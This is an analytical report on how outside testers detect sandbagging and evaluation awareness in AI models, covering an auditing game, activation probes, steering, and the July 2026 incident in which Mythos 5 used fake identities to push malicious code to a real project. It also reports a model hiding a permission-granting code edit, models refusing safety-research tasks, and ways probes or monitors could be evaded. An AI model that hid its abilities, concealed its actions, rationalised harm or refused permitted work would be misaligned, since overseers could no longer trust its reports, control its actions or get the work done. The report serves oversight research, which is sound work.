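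After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a hacking demonstration, and its score rose by about 35 points. They think this would have convinced the blue team that Oak was sandbagging. But the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so a tester who saw the larger gain would have thought Oak was hiding nearly three times as much ability as it was. Much of the extra gain probably came from restoring ability that Oak had lost when the red team modified it. The original Llama model scored 56% before the red team changed it, 15 points more than Oak scored even with its password. The demonstration seems to have restored those 15 points and added about eight more, not much more than the six it added to the original model.

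Honest models also improved, which made the gains hard to interpret during the game. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, so the team kept believing it was a sandbagger. The trusted Llama model gained ten points on the reasoning problems, which made the team less sure of the method as a whole.

The complete results separate the honest models from the sandbaggers more clearly than the verdicts did. Excluding tic-tac-toe, where a model can win again by repeating a winning game, no honest model gained more than ten points, and the sandbaggers gained at least 17 on every test where they were holding back. A cut-off at 15 points would have sorted all five models correctly. But the team did not have the complete results, and a cut-off chosen after learning which models were sandbagging might well fail on other models.

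The improvement in honest models matters much less if the tester only wants to know how dangerous a model could be. She can train every model on a demonstration and use the higher score, whatever caused the gain. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers look into training models this way before testing them for dangerous capabilities, and suggest that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it.

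### What access each method needs

The researchers tried ten methods in all, some of them only after the game. They fall into place in the access scheme of Charnock and colleagues as follows:

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Black-box | Missed Cedar; many false alarms |
| Varying the prompt | Black-box | Misled the team |
| Having the model write the user's next message | Black-box, with control of the chat format | Honest models seemed just as suspicious |
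| Fine-tuning on the same test | Grey-box | Restored hidden ability every time; some honest models also gained |
| Fine-tuning on a different test | Grey-box | Worked on Cedar, not on Oak |
| Fine-tuning against refusals | Grey-box | Restored nothing |
| Probes for deception | Reading activations | Pointed to Cedar, not to Oak |
| Probes for sandbagging (after the game) | Reading activations | Much the same |
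| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Reading activations | Suggestive, but hard to interpret |
| Adding random noise to the weights (after the game) | White-box | Small, inconsistent gains |

The most useful method does not require activations, so a developer could offer it through a fine-tuning interface. Such an interface is part of AL2, the package that Charnock and colleagues think the leading companies could provide. It would need to be fairly flexible, since the blue team adjusted the speed of training by hand for each model and compared several saved copies.

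In phase one, the blue team could see more of its models' internals than either government institute is publicly known to have seen of a closed model, but it still got four out of five wrong. This is evidence that lack of white-box access is not the main constraint on outside testers, at least when they are testing what a model can do. The blue team's bigger obstacles were lack of time, the initial ban on training, and the absence of good grounds for trusting what the activations showed.

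The AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, concludes that the promising methods need deeper access than outside testers often get. Fine-tuning and probes both need such access, but a developer can grant either without the other. A government with limited bargaining power would do better to ask for fine-tuning first.

A helpful-only model would probably not have been a substitute. The blue team trained the models on about 4,000 examples of complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden abilities did not return, and most scores got worse. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities through training, but often with examples much closer to the tests. The US institute often receives models with reduced safeguards, and this result suggests that such models could still hide abilities.

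Activations are still useful when testers can fine-tune a model, though. Fine-tuning requires correct demonstrations, which people may be unable to write for open-ended work such as scientific research. Testers could instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts, but *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can be trained to resist it successfully. A model might also perform well on anything that looks like training and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

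Testers also can't use the gain from fine-tuning to tell whether a model was deceiving them or had just been performing below its best. The institute wants to know because sandbagging could be a sign of other deception. Probes and sparse autoencoders might provide evidence about this, but in phase one the testers did not trust the evidence they had.

### How much weight the result can bear

Taylor and colleagues had only ten models, counting the practice game, and a single blue team, so they do not present the results as detection rates. The scores alone could easily be due to chance. Tossing a coin for each of the five models would give two or fewer right answers half the time, and one or fewer about 19% of the time. The detailed record of how each method went wrong is more informative, but all four sandbaggers in the two games came from the same Llama model, and every test had answers a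 computer could check.

The red team also planted the sandbagging, which may have made the blue team's task harder, because the models had no need to reason about it. A model that decided to sandbag for its own reasons would probably have to work out when and how to do it, and today it might well do so in its chain of thought, where a monitor could catch it. But the planting may also have made the task easier, because fine-tuning may remove a planted habit more easily than it would remove sandbagging that served a model's own goals.

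Taylor and Bloom raise the more basic problem that an honest model may also do better after a change to its prompt, simply because nobody had yet found the best way to ask. A password-locked model is structurally no different. So the blue team may have been looking for a difference that existed more in the red team's records of which models were sandbagging than in the models themselves. Taylor and Bloom suggest that the red team could have trained the honest models to their full ability beforehand, or that the rules could have required sandbaggers that knew they were underperforming.

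The researchers have since released a model called Willow, which was not ready in time for the game but probably comes closer to meeting that last condition. They also regret changing the rules partway through to allow training, which they did when they saw how hard the game was without it. They would have preferred to use several blue teams.

The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after they knew the answers, so those results need particular caution. The autoencoder they used, a second neural network made by the interpretability company Goodfire, turns 8,192 activations into 65,536 possible features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers or another AI model label each feature based on the texts that activate it.

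On 100 ordinary chats, the most common strong feature in Cedar was "The assistant is explaining a programming error and its solution", which was not in the original Llama's top ten. Cedar makes errors on purpose, so this label looks suspicious, but the second most common feature was for Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles. This suggests that testers have a lot of room to pick out the labels that fit their suspicions. On the capability tests, the strongest feature in the original Llama was about explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although it refused nothing. A blue team that had seen this might have accused an honest model. The researchers did not analyse the game's honest models this way, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Taylor and Bloom think more work could make the method look more useful.

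### Replies and follow-ups in 2026

Follow-up work has mostly examined the game's models or tried other methods, without repeating the game with a new blue team. The closest comparison is an Anthropic audit, also of five models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two honest models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. This result and the institute's practice game suggest that current audits can work quite well on models that do little to conceal their behavior.

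Some researchers have looked for signs of sandbagging that a black-box tester could find. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a small Llama model that, when told to sandbag, gave more than half its answers as option E or F. A tester could spot this pattern without knowing how capable the model was. Checking for it would be less useful against a sandbagger like Cedar, since a good enough imitation of a weaker model would also copy the spread of that model's answers, as the paper acknowledges.

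Cooney and colleagues' doubt about password-locked models also applies to the game, because the red team checked only how its models behaved, not whether they believed they were sandbagging. Asking the models might not settle this, since the Llama model behind both sandbaggers is unreliable at reporting on itself. Cooney and colleagues' own maths sandbaggers make a better test case, because they reasoned about sandbagging on 94% of maths questions unlike those in their training. If Cedar and Oak underperformed only by reflex, the probes' failure on Oak is weak evidence of how they would do on a model that knew what it was hiding. It would also be harder to explain why the probes worked on Cedar.

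White-box access may yet let testers restore hidden ability without training. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied three models of seven or eight billion parameters, about a tenth the size of Cedar. They found that early layers encoded the intention to sandbag along a single direction in the activations, and that a later layer used it to produce the answer. When they reset that direction to its honest value at one layer in between, the models recovered their full ability. Testers using this method would not need a demonstration, but they would have to know the honest value, and without the password they might have no honest run to take it from.

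*Propensities Please* (2026) avoids the problem of unknown ability by testing whether a model is willing to sandbag on harmless questions it has already answered correctly. The researchers tell the model that the test stands in for one of dangerous capabilities, and that it must score low to remain in use. If its score drops, they know it could have done better. The drop shows a tendency to sandbag, but not whether the model sandbagged on any particular test of a dangerous capability.

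## What developers have found inside models that outside testers could not see

A model that recognises a test without saying so can mislead even a tester who reads everything it writes. The UK institute faced this problem with Claude Mythos 5, which almost never mentioned that it might be in a test but could often identify one when asked. Anthropic has the weights, so it can look for unspoken suspicion in its models' activations and suppress it to see whether they behave worse. It has found some evidence that its models have such suspicions and that they behave worse when these are suppressed. How much outsiders lose by not having these tools is harder to determine, but the institute and Anthropic each investigated an incident in July 2026, which allows a partial comparison.

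### Reading a suspicion the model does not write down

The simplest method starts from contrasting prompts. A researcher writes some prompts that look like tests and others that look like real use, runs the model on both, and records its activations at one layer. She then subtracts one average from the other:

*d* = (average activation on test prompts) − (average activation on real-use prompts)

She scores a new activation as the institute does in its sandbagging probes, but she uses *d* in place of the fitted coefficients and adds no constant. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for the test prompts and (1, 1) for the others. Then *d* is (2, 0), and only the first number affects the score. The activation (0.5, 9) scores 1 and (3, 9) scores 6, so the second looks more like the activations from the test prompts.

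A probe of this kind tests only for the property its maker chose. An activation verbalizer is more open-ended. It is a language model that takes another model's activation as input and describes in text what the activation represents. A natural language autoencoder adds a check on the description. A second model rebuilds the activation from the text alone, and both models are trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original. If the text leaves out most of the information, the match will be poor. But a close match does not guarantee that a person will read the text correctly, since the text can include invented details that don't affect the rebuilt activation, or wording that the second model uses in a way a person would not expect.

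Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which Mythos Preview inserted code that gave it permission to edit something it should not have been able to reach, then removed the code and presented the removal as innocent tidying. Inside the model, representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and the verbalizer described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic stressed that such cover-ups were extremely rare.

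An outsider with the transcript could have found the inserted code and its removal. The activations added evidence about the purpose, which the model had misdescribed. That evidence is not conclusive, because activations also carry information about the text the model has just read and written. A verbalizer might have inferred a guilty motive from suspicious code, much as a human reader would.

Anthropic also used these tools to look for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), contrast probes combined with a verbalizer found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Taken at face value, these rates mean a tester who read only the text would have missed almost nine in ten cases.

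Rates this low are very sensitive to false alarms, however. Suppose the model had an unspoken suspicion in only 2% of cases, and the method caught 80% of those but also flagged 5% of the rest. The measured rate would be

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.065

which is also 6.5%, and three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. These error rates are invented, and two methods used together should give fewer false alarms than either alone. But the true error rates are hard to establish, because there is no independent record of what Mythos Preview suspected. Apollo Research reports neither error rates nor the number of cases.

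Apollo Research also cites a higher figure from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. But Apollo Research does not say which model or tests Anthropic used, and the figure means little without those details. A model would probably be more suspicious of an artificial scenario than of a real customer's request, so 16% might be alarming or quite ordinary. The figure is not evidence that awareness has risen from 6.5%, which came from a different method, and it does not measure how often a model thinks it is being tested in everyday conversations.

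### Suppressing the suspicion

A model can suspect a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway. To find out whether the suspicion makes a difference, researchers can steer the model by subtracting some multiple of *d* from its activations as it runs:

*h*′ = *h* − α*d*

With *d* = (2, 0) and α = 0.5, the activation (3, 9) becomes (2, 9), which is closer to the average for real use. If the model now behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

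According to Apollo Research's summary, Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found "some increase in certain forms of misaligned behavior". This is stronger evidence than a count of unspoken suspicions because it concerns what the models did. But the summary omits the size of the increase and the kinds of behaviour that got worse.

Steering can also change more than the researcher intends, because *d* contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts. If the test prompts also tended to describe more dangerous situations, *d* might be (2, 0.8), where the second number represents danger. Subtracting it would make the model less alert to danger as well as less suspicious, and the reduced alertness alone might make it behave worse. Steering can also degrade a model. Researchers can check for this by subtracting a random direction of the same size, but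 that check does not rule out an effect from the danger component. In the *AuditBench* experiments, steering models towards honesty had the side effect of making them confess to faults they did not have.

A model may suspect that its surroundings in a test are simulated and do something harmful because no one would get hurt, which makes it look worse than it is. It may also suspect that someone is judging its conduct and behave better than usual. The UK institute now measures these two suspicions separately. If a researcher builds *d* from a general collection of test prompts, *d* may contain both, and the effects of removing them could partly cancel out.

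Researchers can run this experiment more cleanly when a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. They knew which words they had changed, whereas researchers who steer a model can't be sure which concepts they have changed. Editing the chain of thought can't remove a suspicion that the model never writes down. It doesn't require access to activations, but testers do need permission to edit the model's reasoning, which Apollo Research notes is not included in standard black-box access.

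### What the institute could conclude from behaviour

The UK institute has tackled evaluation awareness mainly by making its tests harder for models to recognise. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes its 2025 case study of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. The models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The institute built the simulation on Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for testing how models behave in invented scenarios.

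To check how realistic the simulation was, the staff took real tasks that people at the institute had given Claude, ran summaries of them through the simulation, and asked the models to tell the resulting transcripts from the originals. The models could not do so reliably, so the simulated setting no longer revealed that it was a test. But they could still reliably distinguish the sabotage tests from ordinary work, because the tasks involved adjusting the behaviour and autonomy of future AI models, which was unusual however realistic the setting.

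The AI Security Institute found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot frequently refused the work because they objected to the direction of the research, its scope, or their own involvement in training. Refusals are easy to see in a transcript, but a model that declines a task has no chance to sabotage it, so they leave a gap in the evidence. The gap was smaller in the follow-up on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which the institute reported refused much less often than earlier models.

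The Opus 4.5 snapshot also mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. The institute could not tell whether the snapshot was less suspicious or just less inclined to say so. Activations might have helped to distinguish the two. If the probes had shown little suspicion during the clean runs, the absence of sabotage would have been more reassuring. The probes would have helped less with another of the institute's worries, that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success, because such a model could believe its situation was real and still do nothing.

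### Two inquiries into the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project during a hacking exercise in which the UK institute had deliberately allowed internet access. The project was run by people unconnected with the exercise, and the model used fake identities to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

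The institute wrote in August that it could not be certain when the model understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. In October, the institute and Anthropic published separate inquiries on the same day. They had shared findings while they worked, so any agreement between them is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they had had no contact.

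*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's replay of the most serious run. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its transcript with a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI system simulated its tools' responses. In separate runs, they asked it questions about the maintainer. The researchers had the model's full chain of thought, but the paper describes no analysis of activations.

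With about four of the 16 statements added, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 added, it still continued the attack in every run.

Anthropic also used replays. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic and the institute looked most closely at the same run. The figures for Anthropic below come from Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

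| Inquiry | Where the replay began | Change to the record | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before the attack | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Its own reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | None | Stopped on its own in 2% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Made clear that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
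| UK institute | Just before it submitted the code | 16 statements that the target was real | Continued in all 25 |
| UK institute | Just before it submitted the code | The same, plus a section telling it not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |

A note about harm made a large difference in Anthropic's early replays, while similar information made none in the institute's, which began after the model had already chosen and prepared the attack. Anthropic also found that evidence about real people had little effect by that stage, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". With only 25 runs, the institute could also easily have missed a 5% chance of the model stopping. The direct instruction in the last row worked much better than the facts did, although it still failed three times.

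### What did the model believe?

When the institute asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, the model often said no and gave bad reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as a sign that the environment was fake, though Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. The invalid reasons always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model the researchers compared. The researchers concluded that it was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion would let it continue the task.

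The researchers could not settle what the model believed, though, because their evidence came from its own reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify. The results also depended on how they worded the question. When they asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the comparison often said yes but still attacked in the same circumstances. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

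For the replays, the researchers also edited the summaries Mythos 5 wrote in July, which used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real systems. They replaced these words with neutral language before adding anything. The replays therefore show how the model acts when it has better information than its own summaries gave it in July, but they can't show what it believed at the time.

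It is not clear whether Anthropic read activations for this inquiry. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic discussed this incident along with several of its own, and said it was using interpretability to inspect its models' internal state. But Bot Mutiny's account of the October assessment describes replays, edited transcripts and classification by language models, and does not mention activations. Anthropic could have reproduced the activations from the institute's transcript.

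Anthropic did read activations in its September assessment of four other incidents, in which faulty exercises had left Claude models connected to the internet. One incident also involved Mythos 5, which repeatedly said it was in a simulation. Anthropic reported that the activations "weakly suggested" that some of these statements were inconsistent with the model's internal state or overstated its confidence.

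The assessment's other evidence was at least as informative. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool outputs without the rest of the transcript, and the copies were much more likely to judge that the outputs came from a real system. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. An outsider with the transcript and ordinary access to the model could have run both tests. In a third test, Mythos 5 stopped its attack only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, which suggests that its talk of simulation had some bearing on what it did.

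In July, Anthropic said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Anthropic based the correction on several kinds of evidence, and the evidence from the models' activations was probably among the weaker. It also acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, although it had full access to the models' internals.

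### Why the newer models behaved better

Both inquiries found that newer Claude models attacked less, but they differ on the reason, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. The institute says the newer models may simply have detected that they were being tested.

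The institute's figures come from 100 simulated hacking exercises in which an attack on outsiders was possible but not permitted. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its transcripts, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Some independent evidence makes Anthropic's explanation plausible. In September, the company reported that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate from training. This result does not show how much of the drop from 60% the training accounts for.

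A researcher could use steering to suppress Opus 5.5's suspicion that it is in an alignment test, then see whether the attacks returned. If they did not, and the steering had been shown to work, the case that better training stopped the attacks would be much stronger. An outside tester who can only send prompts can't run this experiment. She can make the scenario more realistic, but this gets harder as models become more capable.

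In the 100 exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools' outputs were fabricated. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, and no one can say whether it would have done so if it had thought the targets were real. The institute left the model out of its main analysis of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be trusted.

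The institute still recommends treating harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model has said it is in one, because models also say this when the situation is real. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that OpenAI found models making such statements in 0.76% of its own internal use, where the work was genuine. In the July incident, a model mistakenly made such a claim during an attack on real people.

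### The argument for equal access

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an organisation that works on independent auditing of AI companies, argued for giving outsiders these tools. They say black-box tests for deception are losing their value because a model that recognises a test can behave well until it is deployed. They want outside evaluators to have access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations.

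Apollo Research and AVERI also ask that a company that uses steering to suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests offer outsiders a version of the model steered the same way. More generally, they want outsiders to have access equivalent to whatever the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative would work as well. The EU's Code of Practice already counts activations and gradients, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators. Apollo Research and AVERI would extend that standard to outsiders, perhaps in isolated facilities that protect the weights.

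Apollo Research tests models for the leading companies, so it has an interest in better access. That doesn't invalidate its argument, but parts of the argument go further than the evidence. Apollo tells evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always materially affects black-box test results. The o3 experiment shows a large effect in one model, and Anthropic's steering shows an effect of unstated size in two others. Mythos 5 attacked in more than half of the institute's simulated exercises and rarely wrote about being tested, so those tests could clearly reveal bad behaviour.

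Apollo Research also argues that a signal is harder to suppress through training in the activations than in the text. This may be true, but the paper offers no experiment to support it. The 2025 auditing game did not test the claim either, because the red team was not allowed to train its models directly against probes. Even if the signal survives training, someone still has to interpret it correctly. When Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents access to descriptions of activations, the agents did not get better at predicting the effect of changing a prompt.

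Written reasoning remains very useful, and Järviniemi and colleagues call it crucial to understanding the July incident. It often contains openly incriminating material. In one replay, Mythos 5 wrote that a public discussion was "presumably staged" while noting that one of the people in it was real. Across the models that attacked, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model's actions are often informative by themselves, too, and can reveal an attack regardless of any reasoning the model left unwritten. After the incident, the institute scanned about 40,000 of its old test transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour that it had missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

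The better argument for using activations is that a model's text may become less reliable. In May 2026 the institute published a report on how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Järviniemi and colleagues connect their findings to that report. A model that reasons its way to a convenient conclusion can describe a harmful action as harmless, and a monitor that reads the reasoning may accept the description. This happened when Anthropic tested new offline monitors on the incidents covered by its September assessment. The monitors missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because its reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

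Rewarding or punishing what a model writes in its chain of thought during training could also teach it to hide its real reasoning, so developers try not to. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally done this in a fraction of its training runs, and traced the problem to software errors. An outside tester who reads the chain of thought cannot know about such an accident unless the company discloses it.

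These findings support the request for parity, though they don't make activations a replacement for text. Suppose a company reports that its model behaved well even when steering had suppressed its suspicion that it was being tested. An outsider with the same steerable model could try it on scenarios the company had not chosen. She could also check whether the steering had made the model less cautious in general, or had failed to remove the suspicion. Without that access, she would have to take the company's word on these points. But a parity rule only obliges companies to share the methods they use, so a company that never examined its model's activations would not have to give outsiders access to them.

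## Ways to let outsiders use a model's internals without giving them the weights

Outside testers could study a model's activations remotely, on the developer's premises, or through hardware that hides the weights from the testers and the tests from the developer. Each arrangement limits what testers can explore and requires them to trust someone, and outsiders have little experience using most of these arrangements on closed models.

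### Why developers hold back

Developers worry most about theft, because nobody can recall a set of weights once it has leaked. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model without restricting access to the files, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites the leak as an example of accidental exposure.

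Deeper access can also reveal how a company designed its model. Charnock and colleagues note that testers could work out a model's size from its log-probabilities. The model computes the scores for its whole vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 tokens, from a single list of, say, 8,192 activations. Across all prompts, the scores can therefore vary in only about 8,192 independent ways, and a tester with enough complete sets of scores can work out that number. A tester who received the activations themselves could simply count them. Testers who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

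Staff also have to build the interface, secure it and supervise its use, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the employees with the right experience may have no time to spare. They suggest appointing one person to deal with each evaluator and adopting standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every test from scratch.

Developers also have reason to be cautious about testers' own security. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR, the independent evaluator, used to run public models, and consumed about $600,000 in credits (The Hacker News, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000*, 2026). In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses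 and increased its spending on security.

In the July incident at the UK institute, the danger came from the models under test, which were running without the developers' cyber filters. The AI Security Institute says it can switch these filters off as a "trusted testing partner". After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says the institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how staff design the tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre helped, and the institute was then able to resume most of its testing. These changes were a response to agents getting out, but a developer deciding whether to share internals would also want to know how well the institute can prevent theft.

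Some refusals have nothing to do with security at the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House asked both companies to keep the models they launched on 22 September from the British testers until American authorities had tested them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share models. Better safeguards would therefore not have helped it in that case.

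### Which kinds of access are riskiest

Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, to rate the risks of giving evaluators different kinds of access. Google supported the project. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. These are their ratings for prompting a model, reading its internals and changing them:

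| Risk | Prompting | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Getting round its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Using it to cause real-world harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
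| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its permission | Medium | Not rated | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing internals is the riskiest kind of access. But their high rating for theft under "Reading internals" is misleading for interpretability, because they put weights and activations in the same category. Someone who can read all the weights can copy the model, which isn't possible with only one layer's activations. A developer that cited this rating to justify refusing an activation interface would be relying on the risk of giving access to weights.

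"Changing internals" is also too broad a category. It covers both permanent changes to the weights, which could affect every later user, and steering, which affects the model only during the run. A tester could still steer a model past its refusals, but developers already let the UK institute work with filters switched off.

Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and open to revision. They also considered only private evaluators and independent researchers. A government institute might be better protected than a small non-profit, or a more attractive target for foreign spies.

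### How much data each kind of access releases

Take a model with 80 layers whose activation lists each contain 8,192 numbers, which is the shape of the Llama model in the auditing game. If each number takes two bytes and the developer records one list per layer, the activations for a single token take up

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 MB. For a transcript of 10,000 tokens that makes 13 GB. The developer can send much less, but every reduction takes away something the tester might have wanted to try.

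| What the developer returns for 10,000 tokens | Size | What the tester can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 13 GB | – |
| Six layers | 983 MB | Look for a signal in the other 74 |
| One layer | 164 MB | Follow a signal from layer to layer |
| One layer, averaged over all tokens | 16 kB | Find a brief lie in a long transcript |
| One probe's score for each token | 20 kB | Fit a different probe |
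| One probe's score for the whole transcript | 2 bytes | See which words set the probe off |

Choosing a layer is difficult because the tester has to do it before she knows where the signal is. FAR.AI's most powerful lie detector read six layers at once. The last step, reducing token scores to a single score, saves only 20 kB and is rarely worth doing. In both the July 2025 studies and the auditing game, researchers could recognise false alarms because they could see which words had caused them.

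These differences add up over a large set of tests. The UK institute's 2025 check for sandbagging covered 2,700 transcripts. If each had 10,000 tokens, the activations from every layer would take up 35 TB and those from one layer 442 GB, while one probe's scores for every token would take up 54 MB.

Small outputs also make theft harder. A model of this shape has about 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB. Suppose an intruder has broken into the developer's server and wants to smuggle the weights out disguised as test results. He would need as much traffic as 11 transcripts produce if the connection normally carries activations from every layer, but as much as seven million produce if it carries token scores at 20 kB per transcript.

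A complete set of activations could also help someone copy the model without breaking in. If a layer only multiplied 8,192 inputs by a grid of weights, anyone with the inputs and outputs for 8,192 sufficiently varied tokens could solve for every weight exactly. One long transcript might be enough. Real layers are more complicated and mix in information from other tokens, so the calculation would be harder, but each layer's inputs and outputs would still be excellent training data for an imitation. Releasing the activations from a single layer avoids most of this danger, because the tester doesn't see that layer's inputs.

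### Activation interfaces and remote probes

Charnock and colleagues use the term "structured access" for arrangements in which outsiders work through a controlled interface and never hold the model. The main options, together with two that rely on people, differ as follows:

| Arrangement | What the tester sends | What she gets back | What she has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation interface | Texts and a choice of layers | Activations | That they come from the right model |
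| Remote probe | Texts and a probe, or labelled examples for training one | Scores | That the developer ran her probe on the right model |
| Steerable endpoint | Prompts, a direction and a strength | The steered model's text | That the developer applied the steering she asked for |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted tests | The outputs both sides agreed on | The chip's maker and the program inside |
| Cryptographic proof | Texts and a stated computation | A result and a proof | That the model in the proof is the one in use |
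| Work on the premises | Her own staff | Whatever the company lets them take out or publish | The company's machines and records |
| Review of the developer's results | Questions | Records and explanations | That the company has left out nothing important |

An interface that returns a model's activations gives the tester more freedom than the other remote arrangements. She can fit and discard probes on her own computers without the developer learning what she tried. This privacy matters because a developer that knew her probe could train a model to evade it. The developer would still see the texts she sent, unless it agreed not to log them.

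Neither institute is publicly known to have used such an interface on a closed model. The nearest precedent is the non-public interface through which Anthropic gave the UK institute some of Mythos 5's token probabilities. Sending activations would take much more bandwidth, since a single layer produces 16 kB per token.

With a remote probe, the developer keeps the activations and returns only scores. A linear probe for one layer is 8,193 numbers long, so it is easy to send. But the probe has to be fitted to the model being tested, so one fitted to Llama won't work on Claude. The developer would have to train the probe on its own servers using the tester's labelled examples, and would then have both the examples and the probe. The tester would also need scores for a varied set of ordinary chats to set a threshold. The auditing game's testers chose a poor baseline, and they could not have corrected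 it if a service had returned only "flagged" or "not flagged".

A tester can also recover the activations when the developer returns only scores. If she sends a probe with a coefficient of 1 for the first activation and 0 for all the others, the score equals the first activation. With 8,192 such probes, she could recover the entire layer. The developer therefore has to limit the number of probes as well as the size of the output. A tester limited to 20 probes could check a few ideas she already had, but she couldn't repeat the study in which Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out what affected probe performance.

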